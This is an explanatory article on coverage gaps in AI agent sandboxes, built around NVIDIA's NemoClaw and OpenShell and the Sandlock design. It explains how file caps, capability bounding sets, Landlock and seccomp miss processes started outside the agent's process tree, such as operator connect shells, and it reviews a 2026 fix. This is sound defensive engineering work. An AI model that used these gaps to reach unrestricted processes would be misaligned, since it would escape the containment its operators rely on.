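# Coverage gaps in AI agent sandboxes: processes started outside the agent's main process tree

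## What an agent sandbox consists of and what a coverage gap is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out. It runs commands, edits files and calls web services, reads the results, and repeats this until it finishes its task. An agent sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files the agent can reach, which network addresses it can contact and how much of the machine's resources it can use. These limits matter because the agent's commands can do real damage if it makes a mistake or follows instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or an email.

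Sandboxes usually set some of their limits on one process (a running program) and rely on every process it starts to inherit them. A process started another way may not have them. NemoClaw, for example, is an NVIDIA package that installs an agent in a sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *Review Sandbox Hardening*, it caps the number of open files at 65,536 for the first process in the sandbox and its descendants, including the agent. The cap does not reach a connect shell, the interactive command line that an operator can open in a running sandbox, because the shell starts outside that process tree. The shell keeps the default of the underlying container software, which for Docker is about 1,048,576 open files, sixteen times as many. NemoClaw's cap of 512 processes does not reach the shell either. NVIDIA advises operators who care about the remaining risk to set both caps in the container software.

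A coverage gap exists when an intended limit does not apply to some process that can act in or for the sandbox. NVIDIA describes the caps as limits on the sandbox user and treats the shells that lack them as a residual risk, so those shells are a coverage gap. If NVIDIA had meant the caps for the agent alone, a shell without them would be a design choice.

The definition also applies to each limit separately. The connect shell is outside two limits, but several others still apply to it. OpenShell, the NVIDIA software underneath NemoClaw, restricts the shell's capabilities, the separate powers into which Linux divides the administrator account's authority. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* also lists connected shells among the processes given a setting that turns off one kind of credential lookup on Amazon's cloud.

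A coverage gap is different from a container escape, in which code in a container gains access to the host, the machine that the container runs on. Opening a connect shell is not an escape, but the shell's higher cap on file descriptors, the numbered handles that processes use for open files and connections, can still do harm. NVIDIA introduced its own cap because Docker's default can exceed what the host allows and let a runaway process use up the available file descriptors. An escape can happen through a kernel flaw even when every limit applies as intended.

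NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Base for Lifecycle and Shields Control* counts the operator among the trusted parties, while the agent process is untrusted. The operator's connect shell still needs a cap, because an operator who connects to look at the agent's work may well run a program that the agent wrote. If that program opens files in an endless loop, it is subject to the shell's cap and not the agent's.

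### Processes, containers and users

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Only the kernel controls the hardware directly, so a process must make a system call to the kernel to open a file or send data. On Linux, a process creates a new process by copying itself. The original is the parent and the copy is the child, which can then load a different program and create children of its own. These parent-child links form a tree. The startup process, or entrypoint, is the first process in a container and normally has the number 1. The main process tree consists of the startup process and all its descendants.

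A Linux container is, roughly, a set of ordinary processes that share namespaces and a cgroup. Linux has no single container object, so container software builds one mainly from these two kernel features. Namespaces determine what a process can see. For example, a process in its own network namespace has its own network interfaces and addresses. A process namespace has its own numbering, so process 1 in a container has a different number on the host. Cgroups, short for control groups, limit the total resources a group of processes can use, such as memory or processor time. A virtual machine provides stricter separation because it runs its own kernel.

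A process can therefore belong to a container without descending from its startup process. Infrastructure can start a new process and place it in the namespaces and cgroup of a container that has been running for days. The new process sees the same files and network as the agent, but its parent is part of the infrastructure. Such a process is a side entry, meaning any process that the infrastructure starts in or for the sandbox and that does not descend from the startup process. Some limits pass from a process to its descendants, while others apply to every process in the container, so a side entry can be subject to the container's limits without inheriting those of the startup process.

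This distinction is easy to miss in product descriptions. According to NVIDIA's OpenShell product page, the sandbox's file and network controls remain in place when the agent runs generated code or launches child processes. That assurance covers the agent's descendant processes, which don't include a connect shell.

Every process also runs under a user account. Root, the administrator, has user number 0 and passes most of the kernel's permission checks automatically. An ordinary user can access only its own files and those that others have shared with it. By default, root in a container has the same user number as root on the host, which makes an escape by a root process especially dangerous. A user namespace changes this by mapping user numbers in the container to different ones on the host. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains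 that on Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, the feature maps root in the container to an unprivileged user on the host, so an attacker who escaped would have few privileges there. OpenShell leaves the feature off by default. Turning it on would not change the cap on how many files a connect shell may open.

### The layers, from the agent down to the kernel

The agent is at the top. The best-known agent in this setting is OpenClaw, an open-source project first released in November 2025 that can run shell commands, handle email and calendars, and extend itself with skills written by third parties. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw within about half a year. It proposes treating the language model the way classic operating-system security treats a user,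 as an untrusted party whose actions something else must check.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw is the next layer down and the one an operator installs. Pirch and colleagues class it as a wrapper, a project that runs an existing agent inside a secure environment because adding security to the agent afterwards is hard and error-prone. It packages OpenClaw and other agents, including Hermes and LangChain's Deep Agents Code. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Architecture Overview*, NemoClaw consists of a command-line tool on the host, an integration layer for each agent, and a blueprint. The blueprint is a versioned package containing the sandbox image (the files from which the container starts), a network policy and related settings.

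OpenShell, also from NVIDIA, sits below NemoClaw and can run agents without it. It has three parts that matter here:

- The gateway manages sandboxes from outside. It keeps their policies, checks who is asking, and coordinates connections into them. (OpenClaw has a process of its own called a gateway, which runs inside the sandbox next to the agent. "Gateway" on its own means OpenShell's.)
- The supervisor starts the agent under restrictions and enforces the policy.
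- The compute driver creates the sandbox on a particular platform, such as Docker, Podman, Kubernetes or a virtual machine.

NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes the design of May 2026, in which the supervisor ran inside every sandbox and launched the agent as a restricted child process. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes the current design, in which the supervisor runs outside the sandbox. It runs in its own container under Docker and Podman, in a separate pod (a group of containers) under Kubernetes, and as a host process for virtual machines. A smaller component stays in the sandbox to start the agent, run commands and provide terminals, but it makes no policy decisions.

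The container runtime sits beneath OpenShell, where it creates the namespaces and cgroups and starts the first process. NVIDIA's part ends at this layer, because Docker, Podman and Kubernetes have their own developers. OpenShell's compute drivers translate requests into a form each platform accepts, but not always in the same way. According to NVIDIA's *Manage Sandboxes*, as of May 2026 Docker and Podman applied an operator's processor and memory figures as runtime limits, whereas the virtual machine driver accepted the same figures but left the machine's allocation unchanged. The Linux kernel is the lowest layer. Its own community develops it, and the host's owner chooses and updates it.

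Several components in such a stack can enforce what an operator thinks of as a single limit. One example is protection against fork bombs, programs that copy themselves until the machine has no room for more processes. OpenShell's best-practices guide places this protection in the process layer, which OpenShell enforces with system call filters and reduced privileges. NemoClaw's security overview also places it in the process layer, but lists the container runtime as the enforcer. The hardening page adds NemoClaw's startup script, which sets a cap of 512 processes. These accounts can all be true, since each layer may contribute something, but none of them alone is enough to work out which processes the protection reaches.

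### Creating a sandbox, then connecting to it

An operator begins by running NemoClaw's onboarding command. NemoClaw checks that the host and the gateway are ready, finds the right blueprint and verifies its digest (a fingerprint that changes if the contents change). It then validates the chosen model provider and credentials, works out what it needs to create or update, and makes these changes through OpenShell.

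OpenShell's compute driver then creates a container for the agent and an accompanying supervisor, sets up a protected channel between them, and builds the boundary. Under Docker and Podman, building the boundary includes turning off the agent container's own networking, so all traffic has to go through the supervisor. The supervisor confirms that the boundary is in place, and NVIDIA specifies that nothing launches before this confirmation. The component in the sandbox then starts its workload as a non-root user without capabilities. From that point, two Linux features apply: Landlock, which lets a process restrict its own later access to files, and seccomp, which filters system calls. In a NemoClaw sandbox, the startup script also sets the two caps, and the agent is then started from that script.

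The second kind of process start happens whenever the operator accesses the sandbox. OpenShell's connect command opens a session over SSH, the standard protocol for remote command lines, and can also attach a code editor such as VS Code or Cursor. Other commands run a single program in the sandbox or copy files in and out.

The two starts are easiest to see in the spring 2026 design, for which *Sandbox Architecture*, a document from OpenShell's code repository, gives the order of events. OpenShell's program in the sandbox loads the policy, prepares the directories, creates a network namespace and starts the proxy that inspects outgoing traffic. It then starts an SSH server and, as a separate step, the agent's process. Just before the agent's own program begins, the new process enters the network namespace, gives up its privileges and comes under Landlock and seccomp. When an operator connects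 later, the request travels through the gateway, which according to *Sandbox Connect Architecture* authenticates it with a short-lived token, and the SSH server opens a shell. The result is a tree with two branches:

```
OpenShell's program in the sandbox
├── NemoClaw's startup script (sets the two caps)
│   └── the agent and the commands it runs
└── SSH server
    └── connect shell
```

The SSH server receives the policy and a handle on the network namespace when it starts, so OpenShell can restrict each new shell. NemoClaw's script runs on the other branch of the process tree, so the shell starts without going through it.

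NVIDIA writes that the caps apply to the "PID 1 entrypoint process tree", where PID means the process number. That phrase fits exactly if an operator launches NemoClaw's image directly, because NemoClaw's entrypoint is then process 1. If OpenShell manages the sandbox, process 1 is OpenShell's own program, and the connect shell is literally among its descendants. Coverage depends on the process at which the limit was set, so the relevant startup process in a managed sandbox is NemoClaw's entrypoint, one step below OpenShell's program.

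A side entry can also happen without a person typing at a keyboard. In the spring 2026 design, a command that the operator supplied while creating the sandbox also ran over SSH, as did file uploads. Each of these has to be tested to find out whether a particular limit applies to it, because the connect shell's behavior is not enough to tell.

### Complete mediation

A coverage gap violates complete mediation, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They stated it as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority" and considered it the main foundation of a protection system. It covers initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Opening a shell to see what an agent has been doing is maintenance,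 so by their account it needs the same checks as the agent's ordinary work.

Saltzer and Schroeder listed denial of use, such as crashing a system so that others cannot work, as a security violation alongside unauthorized reading and unauthorized changes. A cap on open files is within their subject because it stops one process from starving the rest. It is still a slightly awkward fit for a principle about access, because the kernel does check the count against a cap every time a program in a connect shell opens a file. It checks against the wrong cap, the runtime's default, because nobody gave that process NemoClaw's figure.

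They come closest to this situation when they advise scepticism about checking authority once and remembering the answer for speed, because the remembered answer has to change whenever the authority does. A limit that a script sets once, on one process, resembles such a remembered answer. It is correct for the processes it applies to, but no later step checks whether the rest of the sandbox matches what the designer intended.

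Their other principles help explain why such gaps can last. They observed that mistakes that open an unwanted path do not show up in normal use, because normal use does not try the path. An operator who connects and lists some files will not notice that a cap is set to a million. They also preferred designs that deny access by default, since a mistake in such a design tends to refuse something, and people notice refusals quickly. A connect shell without NemoClaw's caps instead falls back to a more generous setting, and everything keeps working.

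Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A violation calls for a careful look, after which the designer may decide that it is unimportant. An operator who is the only user of a machine might reasonably decide that about the file cap. Finding the violations is harder. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, and that proving a system meets it means showing that its designers anticipated every threat. For coverage, that means knowing every way a process can start, but no single party built all the layers of a NemoClaw sandbox.

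## How a limit comes to apply to a process

A process copies itself with the fork system call, or the more general clone, and loads a different program with execve, which replaces the code but keeps the process. NemoClaw's two caps remain in place after both steps, so they apply to every command the agent runs. They do not apply to a connect shell, because the infrastructure starts it separately.

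Linux limits attach to processes in four ways, which differ mainly in that last case.

| How the limit attaches | A parent creates a child | The child runs a new program | The infrastructure starts a process separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | The child gets the parent's limit | The limit stays | The process has the limits of whichever process started it |
| Group membership | The child begins in the parent's group | Membership stays | The limit applies once the process is in the group |
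| User identity | The child has the same user | The user usually stays the same | The limit applies if the process runs as that user |
| Position behind a boundary | The child is behind the same boundary | The position stays | The process has to enter the namespace, or start inside the virtual machine |

### Inheritance

The kernel keeps resource limits for each process, such as the cap on its open files. According to the Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)*, a child inherits its parent's limits and keeps them when it runs a new program. Each limit has a soft value, which the kernel enforces, and a hard value, which is the maximum for the soft one. An unprivileged process can set its soft value anywhere up to the hard value, and it can lower the hard value but not raise it again. If a startup script lowers only the soft value, any descendant can raise it back up to the hard value. Lowering the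 hard value too prevents unprivileged descendants started afterwards from exceeding the new limit.

The open-file limit applies to each process separately. NemoClaw sets it at 65,536, so 512 processes could in principle hold more than 33 million files open between them. The limit restrains a single runaway process, but it does little against many of them unless something also limits their number.

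A process with enough privilege can change the resource limits of another running process, so infrastructure can correct the limits of a process it has started outside the agent's main process tree. But a process can apply seccomp and Landlock only to itself, so whoever starts the process has to arrange for them before the new program begins.

The bounding set, the ceiling on the capabilities a process can gain when it runs a new program, also passes from parent to child. Execve leaves it unchanged, and a process that has removed a capability from the set cannot put it back, according to the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*. The set matters most for root. When a root process runs a program, the kernel normally calculates its new capabilities like this:

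```
new permitted set = inheritable set ∪ bounding set
```

The permitted set contains the capabilities a process may use, and the inheritable set contains those it has marked to keep. If a root process gives up a capability but leaves it in the bounding set, it gets that capability back with the next program it runs. When a root process starts outside the main process tree, its capabilities depend on the process that started it. If that parent has a full bounding set, the new process can end up with every capability, even though root processes in the main tree have only a few.

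A process that will switch from root to an ordinary user normally has to shrink its bounding set first, because shrinking the set requires a capability that the process would lose in the switch. Shrinking the set does not restrict capabilities that are already in the inheritable set, so a process can still gain those by running a program file marked to accept them.

The no-new-privileges flag carries over through fork, clone and execve, and no process can turn it off once it is set, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*. Some program files are marked to run as their owner, often root, no matter who launches them. With the flag on, such a program runs as the user who launched it. The flag covers only privileges gained through execve, so a process that already has the right capability can still switch to another user.

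According to the Linux kernel documentation, if every process of a given user has the flag, that user cannot gain privileges by directly attacking specially marked programs. An attacker would first have to compromise a process without the flag. The protection therefore depends partly on coverage, because a single process started outside the main tree, under the same user and without the flag, gives the attacker such a target.

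A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs on each system call to decide whether to allow it. The Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* states that a child process inherits its parent's filters and that a process keeps its filters after calling execve. A process can add more filters if the existing ones permit it. The kernel then runs all of them and acts on the most severe result, so a descendant can tighten the restrictions but not loosen them.

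To install a filter, a process needs either the no-new-privileges flag or CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a powerful capability. Without this rule, an ordinary user could install a filter that blocks a program's attempt to give up root but reports success. The user could then launch a privileged program under the filter, and it would continue as root, running code that was meant to run as an ordinary user.

With Landlock, a Linux kernel feature for restricting processes, a new child process inherits its parent's restrictions, and nothing can remove them (Salaün, *Landlock*, kernel documentation, 2026). A process can add more rule sets, up to 16 layers, and every layer must then allow an action.

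In an earlier article, also titled *Landlock*, Salaün gives an example with four processes. P1 starts P2, then restricts itself, then starts P3. P1 and P3 are now under the same rule set, but P2 is unrestricted because it already existed. When P3 adds a second rule set and starts P4, both sets apply to P3 and P4. P2 and P3 are both children of P1, so ancestry alone does not determine whether a limit applies. A process passes on an inherited limit only to the children it starts after the limit is in place.

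A similar gap can occur within one process. Many programs run several threads, which execute separately but share memory. Before version 8 of Landlock's programming interface, a rule set applied only to the thread that applied it and that thread's children. The process's other threads, and anything they started, stayed unrestricted. Version 8 added an option to apply the rule set to all of a process's threads at once. Salaün notes that a program that doesn't use this option still gets the older behavior. Seccomp has a comparable option, which attaches the filter to none of the threads if any of them cannot take it.

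The unrestricted threads also undermine the restricted one. Salaün warns against treating threads as security boundaries, because any thread can alter the memory its siblings use and so control what they do. According to the older article, a program should restrict itself while it has only one thread.

Landlock also does not restrict files that a process opened before applying the rules. A process can pass an open file to another process, and the file keeps the Landlock properties it had when it was opened. If a side entry passes an open file to the agent, the agent therefore gains access that its own rules might have denied.

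Landlock gives processes started outside the agent's main process tree some protection from the agent. A restricted process cannot use the kernel's debugging interface on a process outside its own Landlock restrictions, so an agent under Landlock cannot use it to take over an unrestricted shell. Stopping the agent from sending signals to the shell, or from connecting to services the shell runs, requires extra rules and a recent enough kernel.

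### Group membership

A group limit applies to a cgroup as a whole. A child process starts in its parent's cgroup, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, and stays there when it runs a new program. A side entry therefore starts in its parent's cgroup, which may belong to the infrastructure. In that case, the sandbox's group limits apply only if the infrastructure moves the side entry into the sandbox's cgroup.

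The infrastructure can move a running process into a control group at any time by writing the process's ID to the file that lists the group's members. Each write moves one process with all its threads. Any children the process already has stay in their current groups, so if a process outside the agent's main process tree will start commands, the infrastructure has to move it before it starts the first one.

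The kernel can cap the number of tasks in a group, counting each thread separately. Once the group reaches its cap, fork and clone fail with an error. The Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller* gives an example with a cap of two. A shell in the group can run one command at a time, but when it tries to run two commands joined by a pipe, the kernel blocks the second.

Anyone with the necessary authority can move an existing process into the group, even if this takes the group over its limit. Suppose the agent has filled its group and an operator connects to find out why. The infrastructure can still place the operator's shell in the group, but the shell cannot start any commands until enough other processes have ended. Operators may find this inconvenient, but it prevents the shell from adding to the overload.

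Groups can contain other groups. A process is subject to the strictest limit set on its own group or any group containing it, even if its own group has no limit. A group limit applies to the combined usage of the agent and the shell, whereas an inherited limit applies to each separately.

Some limits cannot be set on a group. The *config linux* part of the standard container specification lists the resources that groups can restrict: processor time, memory, input and output, the number of processes, network, and RDMA, a fast form of networking. Open files are not on the list, so a designer can move a cap on the number of processes to the group but has to apply an open-file cap to each process some other way.

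### User identity

A child process runs as the same user as its parent, and running a new program normally doesn't change the user, except with the specially marked files described above. When infrastructure starts a process separately, it sets the user. If it runs the process as the sandbox's ordinary user, the kernel applies that user's file permissions, regardless of the process's parent. If it runs the process as root, file permissions restrict the process far less.

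The standard resource limit on the number of processes is easy to misread because each process inherits its own cap, but the kernel compares that cap with the total number of processes and threads the user has. According to the Linux man-pages, fork fails when that total is at or above the cap of the process calling it.

Suppose an agent has a cap of 512 and a separately started shell, running as the same user, has no cap. The agent's tree contains 12 processes and the shell has started 500, all with a single thread. The shell's processes count toward the agent's cap, so the total is 512 and the agent cannot create another process. The shell can still create more because it has no cap.

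The total covers all of the user's processes, which may be in more than one container. If two containers run their agents under the same user number on the host, an agent running many processes in one can prevent the agent in the other from starting commands. A user namespace can avoid this by giving the containers different user numbers on the host. The limit does not apply to root or to processes with either of two administrative capabilities. A group limit on the number of processes counts each container's processes separately and also applies to root.

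### Position behind a boundary

Some limits, such as OpenShell's network control, depend on where a process runs. The sandbox has its own network namespace, connected to the outside by a virtual cable, and OpenShell's proxy listens at the far end. Programs can normally bypass a proxy by ignoring their proxy settings, but NVIDIA explains that a program in this sandbox can reach only the proxy because there is no other route.

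A child process starts in its parent's network namespace, and calling execve does not move it. A process started by the infrastructure therefore stays in the infrastructure's network namespace until it joins the sandbox's with the setns system call. Joining requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, so the process must do it before giving up its privileges. Linux has a separate namespace for each kind of resource, so the process can join the sandbox's mount namespace, which gives it the agent's view of the files, and remain outside the network namespace that restricts the agent's network access.

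A process that joins a namespace does not acquire the limits that processes already in it have inherited. Salaün describes namespaces as views of the kernel's resources that do not in themselves enforce an access policy. A process's namespaces can change during its lifetime, which is one reason Landlock's rules are not tied to them. A shell that has joined all of the agent's namespaces sees the same files as the agent, but Landlock restricts it only if the shell or one of its ancestors applied the rules.

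A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a process on the host cannot simply join it. Infrastructure has to start the process through a program inside the machine, and everything started there, including connect shells, is behind the boundary. The machine's memory and processor allocation therefore covers the agent and all side entries inside it together. The host cannot easily treat them differently, because a separate operating system manages them. Any stricter limit for the agent alone has to come from the guest's kernel, where the same questions about inheritance, groups and users come up again.

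### Limits in the configuration and limits a process sets on itself

Container software reads a container's settings from a configuration file. The Open Container Initiative, which maintains the common specification for container runtimes, defines what this file may contain. Its group settings apply to the whole container. Other settings describe a process to be started, and LF Energy's *Container Runtimes* lists resource limits, the bounding set and the no-new-privileges flag among them. The runtime can apply these process settings to each process it starts, including a shell that an operator requests days later.

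This file does not include limits that the startup process sets on itself, so the runtime has no record of them and cannot apply them to other processes.

For example, a container's configuration might cap open files at 4,096 per process and limit the container's control group to 200 processes. The container's startup script lowers its own open-file cap to 1,024, applies a Landlock rule set that makes one directory read-only, and starts a worker. When an operator later requests a shell, the runtime starts it with the configured settings, including the 4,096-file cap, and places it in the container's control group and namespaces.

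The worker can open about a thousand files and cannot write to the protected directory. The shell can open four times as many files and can write to the directory if ordinary file permissions allow it. Both share the group's 200-process limit. If the designer meant the lower file cap only for the worker, this setup is correct. If the cap was meant for everything in the container, the shell is a coverage gap, and setting the cap to 1,024 in the configuration would close it. NVIDIA's advice to set NemoClaw's caps in the container software is the same fix.

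The directory limit is harder to fix. A process uses Landlock to restrict itself, so some program has to apply the rules in each process that the runtime starts. A small launcher could apply them and then run the requested program, provided every route into the container goes through the launcher.

Salaün still makes a good case for self-restriction, arguing that policies written separately from a program tend to be too broad because the people writing them do not know what a particular run needs. For example, an image viewer can give up access to everything except the picture the user asked for, while a configuration file written in advance has to allow the whole picture folder. Since each Landlock layer adds to the restrictions already in place, a designer can put a broad limit around every process and let each program narrow its own access further.

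### OpenShell's order of enforcement

OpenShell combines most of these mechanisms, and NVIDIA publishes the order in which its supervisor applies them. The sequence describes a supervisor that is the parent of the agent's process, as in the spring 2026 design:

1. The supervisor uses privileged helper programs to prepare the sandbox, including its network namespace.
2. It turns on the no-new-privileges flag for itself and installs an early seccomp filter across all its threads. The filter blocks mounting file systems, loading kernel modules and some other sensitive operations.
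3. The new child process enters the sandbox's network namespace.
4. The child switches from root to the sandbox's ordinary user and group.
5. It turns off core dumps, the copies of a program's memory that Linux can save after a crash.
6. It applies the Landlock rules for files.
7. It installs the full seccomp filter.

NVIDIA gives two reasons for this order. Preparing the network namespace depends on privileged helpers, so it comes first. Switching users requires reading the system's lists of users and groups, so it comes before Landlock restricts access to those files.

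The kernel's rules explain much of the rest of the order. Entering the network namespace requires a capability that the child loses when it stops being root, so it has to enter first. The early filter deliberately allows setns so that the child can enter, and the full filter blocks setns afterwards. Applying the full filter earlier would keep the child out of the namespace, and omitting it would remove one barrier to leaving.

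The no-new-privileges flag must be set before the child applies Landlock and the full filter. By then the child runs as an ordinary user without capabilities, and the kernel accepts these restrictions from such a process only if the flag is set. The flag does not block the user switch, because switching users does not involve execve.

Before creating the child process, the supervisor checks which version of Landlock the kernel supports and opens the directories named in the policy. The child applies the Landlock rules after it stops running as root. By default, OpenShell starts the agent even if Landlock is unavailable.

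The sequence also determines which processes each restriction applies to. The flag and the early filter are set on the supervisor itself, so every process it starts from then on inherits them. The steps from network entry onwards apply to one child at a time, so the supervisor has to repeat them for every process it starts directly, including each connect shell. Any process for which it skips these steps will lack the restrictions they impose.

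OpenShell's seven-step sequence turns off core dumps, partly by setting a resource limit to zero, so a shell that goes through the sequence gets that limit. NemoClaw's caps on open files and processes are also resource limits, but NemoClaw's startup script sets them after OpenShell has finished. A connect shell that went through all seven steps would therefore still lack those caps.

### Sandlock: restriction for each command

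*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that relies almost entirely on self-restriction. The sandbox needs no root access, container image, cgroup or namespaces. It is meant for an agent that works on a developer's own machine, alongside the developer's source code and login keys, and may run dozens of short commands a minute.

For each command, Sandlock creates a child process, which applies Landlock to itself and then installs a seccomp filter. The filter blocks some system calls and sends others to a supervisor in the parent process, which decides each one, for example by checking the destination of a network connection. The child loads the requested program only once the supervisor is ready, so no untrusted code runs during setup. Every process the program starts inherits the restrictions.

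Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock's startup overhead on a six-core workstation by running a program that only prints text. Over 20 runs, the median time was about 5 milliseconds longer with Sandlock than without it. The complete run with Sandlock took about 6 milliseconds, 44 times faster than with Docker. This is fast enough for an agent to have a fresh sandbox for every command, instead of one long-lived sandbox that processes started outside the main process tree have to join later.

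Sandlock is designed to confine commands that may contain an attacker's code. It relies on a trusted kernel, Sandlock supervisor and agent runtime (the software that embeds Sandlock and launches the agent's commands). It is not designed to protect against kernel flaws, privileged local attackers or deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's shared resources.

Sandlock's coverage depends on trusting the agent runtime to launch every command through it. A command launched any other way has none of Sandlock's limits, and there is no group or container to impose them. Wang and Zheng tested ten cases in which Sandlock should allow or block something, including forbidden file access, a connection to an unapproved host and too many processes, and it behaved as intended in all ten. The tested commands ran under Sandlock, so the results are good evidence that its limits work where it applies them.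 They don't show whether a particular agent runtime uses Sandlock for every command, which each product that embeds it would have to check.

Sandlock also limits resources without cgroups. Its supervisor intercepts the calls that create processes and keeps a separate count for each sandbox, excluding threads. Linux's per-user limit instead counts all of a user's processes together. For memory, the supervisor adds up the address space that programs request and terminates a program that requests too much. For open files, Sandlock uses an ordinary inherited limit. Wang and Zheng consider these limits sufficient for trusted but faulty code that uses too much by accident, but acknowledge that cgroups are stronger against a program that tries to exhaust the kernel's memory.

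An agent runtime can also apply Sandlock to itself. After starting up, it gives up access to files and network ports it no longer needs, and commands it launches later inherit those restrictions even if it launches them without the wrapper. This mode provides only the fixed Landlock rules, because the supervisor has to be a separate parent process. An unwrapped command still couldn't read the forbidden files, but Sandlock wouldn't limit its memory or the number of processes it starts.

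## Shells opened by the orchestrator: the NemoClaw and OpenShell case

OpenShell's developers discuss their changes publicly on GitHub, so readers can follow how they decided what should apply to a connect shell. In 2026 they changed how OpenShell limits the number of processes in a sandbox and worked on how it restricts capabilities. In both cases they chose to apply the limit where it covers more processes. The cap on open files stayed in NemoClaw's startup script, so it does not apply to connect shells.

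### Capabilities in June 2026

In June 2026, NemoClaw's startup process itself removed ten capabilities from its bounding set before starting the agent's services, according to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Image Hardening*. They included CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which allows mounting file systems and much else; CAP_SYS_PTRACE, which lets a process inspect and alter others; and CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, which lets a process ignore file permissions. The agent and its commands inherited the reduced bounding set.

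NemoClaw could remove the dangerous capabilities only on some hosts. A process needs a capability called CAP_SETPCAP to shrink its bounding set, and NemoClaw also relied on a helper program, capsh. If either was missing, the startup process logged a warning and continued with whatever capabilities the container software had granted. An optional setting, NEMOCLAW_REQUIRE_CAP_DROP, made NemoClaw fail closed instead, meaning the agent started only if NemoClaw had verified that the dangerous capabilities were gone. NVIDIA left the setting off by default because many machines cannot remove the capabilities, including many cloud virtual machines, Docker Desktop and WSL, the Linux environment in Windows.

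An earlier version of NVIDIA's page listed the same ten capabilities and stated, without these conditions, that the startup process removes them. NVIDIA later added that the removal was best effort.

The optional check also covered less than its name suggests. NVIDIA noted that it "covers the agent process tree only", so a sandbox could pass the check while an operator's connect shell kept a larger bounding set.

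### Moving the removal into OpenShell

The shell's larger bounding set came from the container. In the spring 2026 design, the supervisor ran inside the sandbox's container and needed strong capabilities, such as CAP_SYS_ADMIN for entering a network namespace. The container software therefore had to grant these capabilities to the container, and the supervisor's children inherited them in their bounding sets. Removing them from the whole container would have disabled the supervisor, so OpenShell had to remove them from each child's bounding set after creating the child and before the child loaded its program.

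On June 25, alangou (2026) proposed this in *fix(supervisor): drop sandbox child capability bounding set*, OpenShell's pull request 2001. A pull request is a proposed change that other developers review before it joins the main code. (Contributors appear under their GitHub user names. alangou signed the change as Adrien Langou of NVIDIA.) The pull request adds the removal to a function that OpenShell already used to reduce the privileges of new processes in the sandbox. Workloads and connect shells both go through that function, so one change could cover both.

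The function sets the new process's groups, empties its bounding set and then switches it from root to the sandbox's ordinary user. The process loses CAP_SETPCAP in that switch, so a NemoClaw script that starts as an ordinary user cannot empty the bounding set. The script also would not run for a connect shell.

The new code also removes more capabilities than NemoClaw's did. It reads the highest capability number from the kernel and removes every capability from zero up to that number, rather than using a list of dangerous ones. If a later kernel adds a capability, OpenShell removes it without anyone having to update a list.

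It is unclear how serious the original gap was. The name of alangou's branch mentions Docker sandboxes that run as root with CAP_SYS_ADMIN and includes the word "high", presumably a severity rating, but in the discussion alangou called the change a "defense-in-depth fix". OpenShell's published setup sequence supports that description, because the no-new-privileges flag already stops the supervisor's children from regaining capabilities by running a specially marked program. Emptying the bounding set adds a second barrier, which would matter if a process started without the flag. alangou's pull request does not mention anyone exploiting the gap.

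### The review finding on Podman

A reviewer, elezar, found that the new code would have had no effect under OpenShell's Podman driver, which removed CAP_SETPCAP from the supervisor's container. Removing unneeded capabilities is normally good practice, but the supervisor now needed CAP_SETPCAP to take capabilities away from its children, because the kernel does not let a process shrink its bounding set without it.

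The first version of the function returned success if the process lacked CAP_SETPCAP or if the kernel rejected the first removal for lack of permission. Under Podman, the workload or connect shell would then have started with its bounding set unchanged, and the calling code would have received no error.

elezar, who wrote the review with help from the coding agent Codex, suggested two possible repairs. OpenShell could let the supervisor keep CAP_SETPCAP until it had set up the child, or it could refuse to start a process whose bounding set it could not empty. The second repair would still tolerate a missing CAP_SETPCAP in the one harmless case, when the set is already empty:

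| Situation when OpenShell sets up a process | First version of the change | Refusal rule suggested in review |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell can shrink the bounding set | Empties the set and starts the process | Empties the set and starts the process |
| OpenShell cannot shrink the set, but it is already empty | Starts the process | Starts the process |
| OpenShell cannot shrink the set, and capabilities remain in it | Reports success and starts the process | Refuses to start the process |

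The tests would not have caught the problem. alangou had written a regression test, but it skipped itself when CAP_SETPCAP was unavailable, as it was under Podman. Another test is named for the requirement that SSH sessions always call the shared function, but a test of that kind can pass even when the function has no effect. alangou also ran end-to-end tests, and the platforms listed by name were Kubernetes and Docker.

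A second reviewer, johntmyers, agreed because each compute driver can remove capabilities of its own, which affects code that is supposed to work the same way under every driver. Moving capability removal into shared code ensured that OpenShell would attempt it for each new process. Whether the attempt succeeded still depended on which capabilities the driver had left the supervisor.

alangou revised the change on June 26. johntmyers approved of the result but pointed out that the Podman driver's README still described CAP_SETPCAP as removed, so the revised driver evidently keeps it. The supervisor therefore holds one more capability so that the processes it starts can hold fewer. That is a reasonable exchange if the supervisor is trusted and the agent is not.

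The revision also replaced some of alangou's own low-level code with capctl, a library for handling capabilities. elezar had suggested it because it can clear a whole bounding set, including capabilities newer than the library. alangou had first wanted to add the library later, partly to avoid delaying the fix for the NemoClaw team.

On June 29, alangou corrected the README and turned on automatic merging, which adds a change to the main code once it meets the project's remaining requirements. The pull request was still open then. NVIDIA's later documentation describes the outcome alangou was aiming for but doesn't identify the change that achieved it.

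The Podman case has since become more relevant to NemoClaw. According to NVIDIA's release notes, NemoClaw v0.0.119, released after this review, added native support for rootless Podman, which runs without administrator rights on the host. A fault in OpenShell's Podman driver can now affect people who installed NemoClaw and never chose OpenShell separately.

### Who enforces capability limits in December 2026

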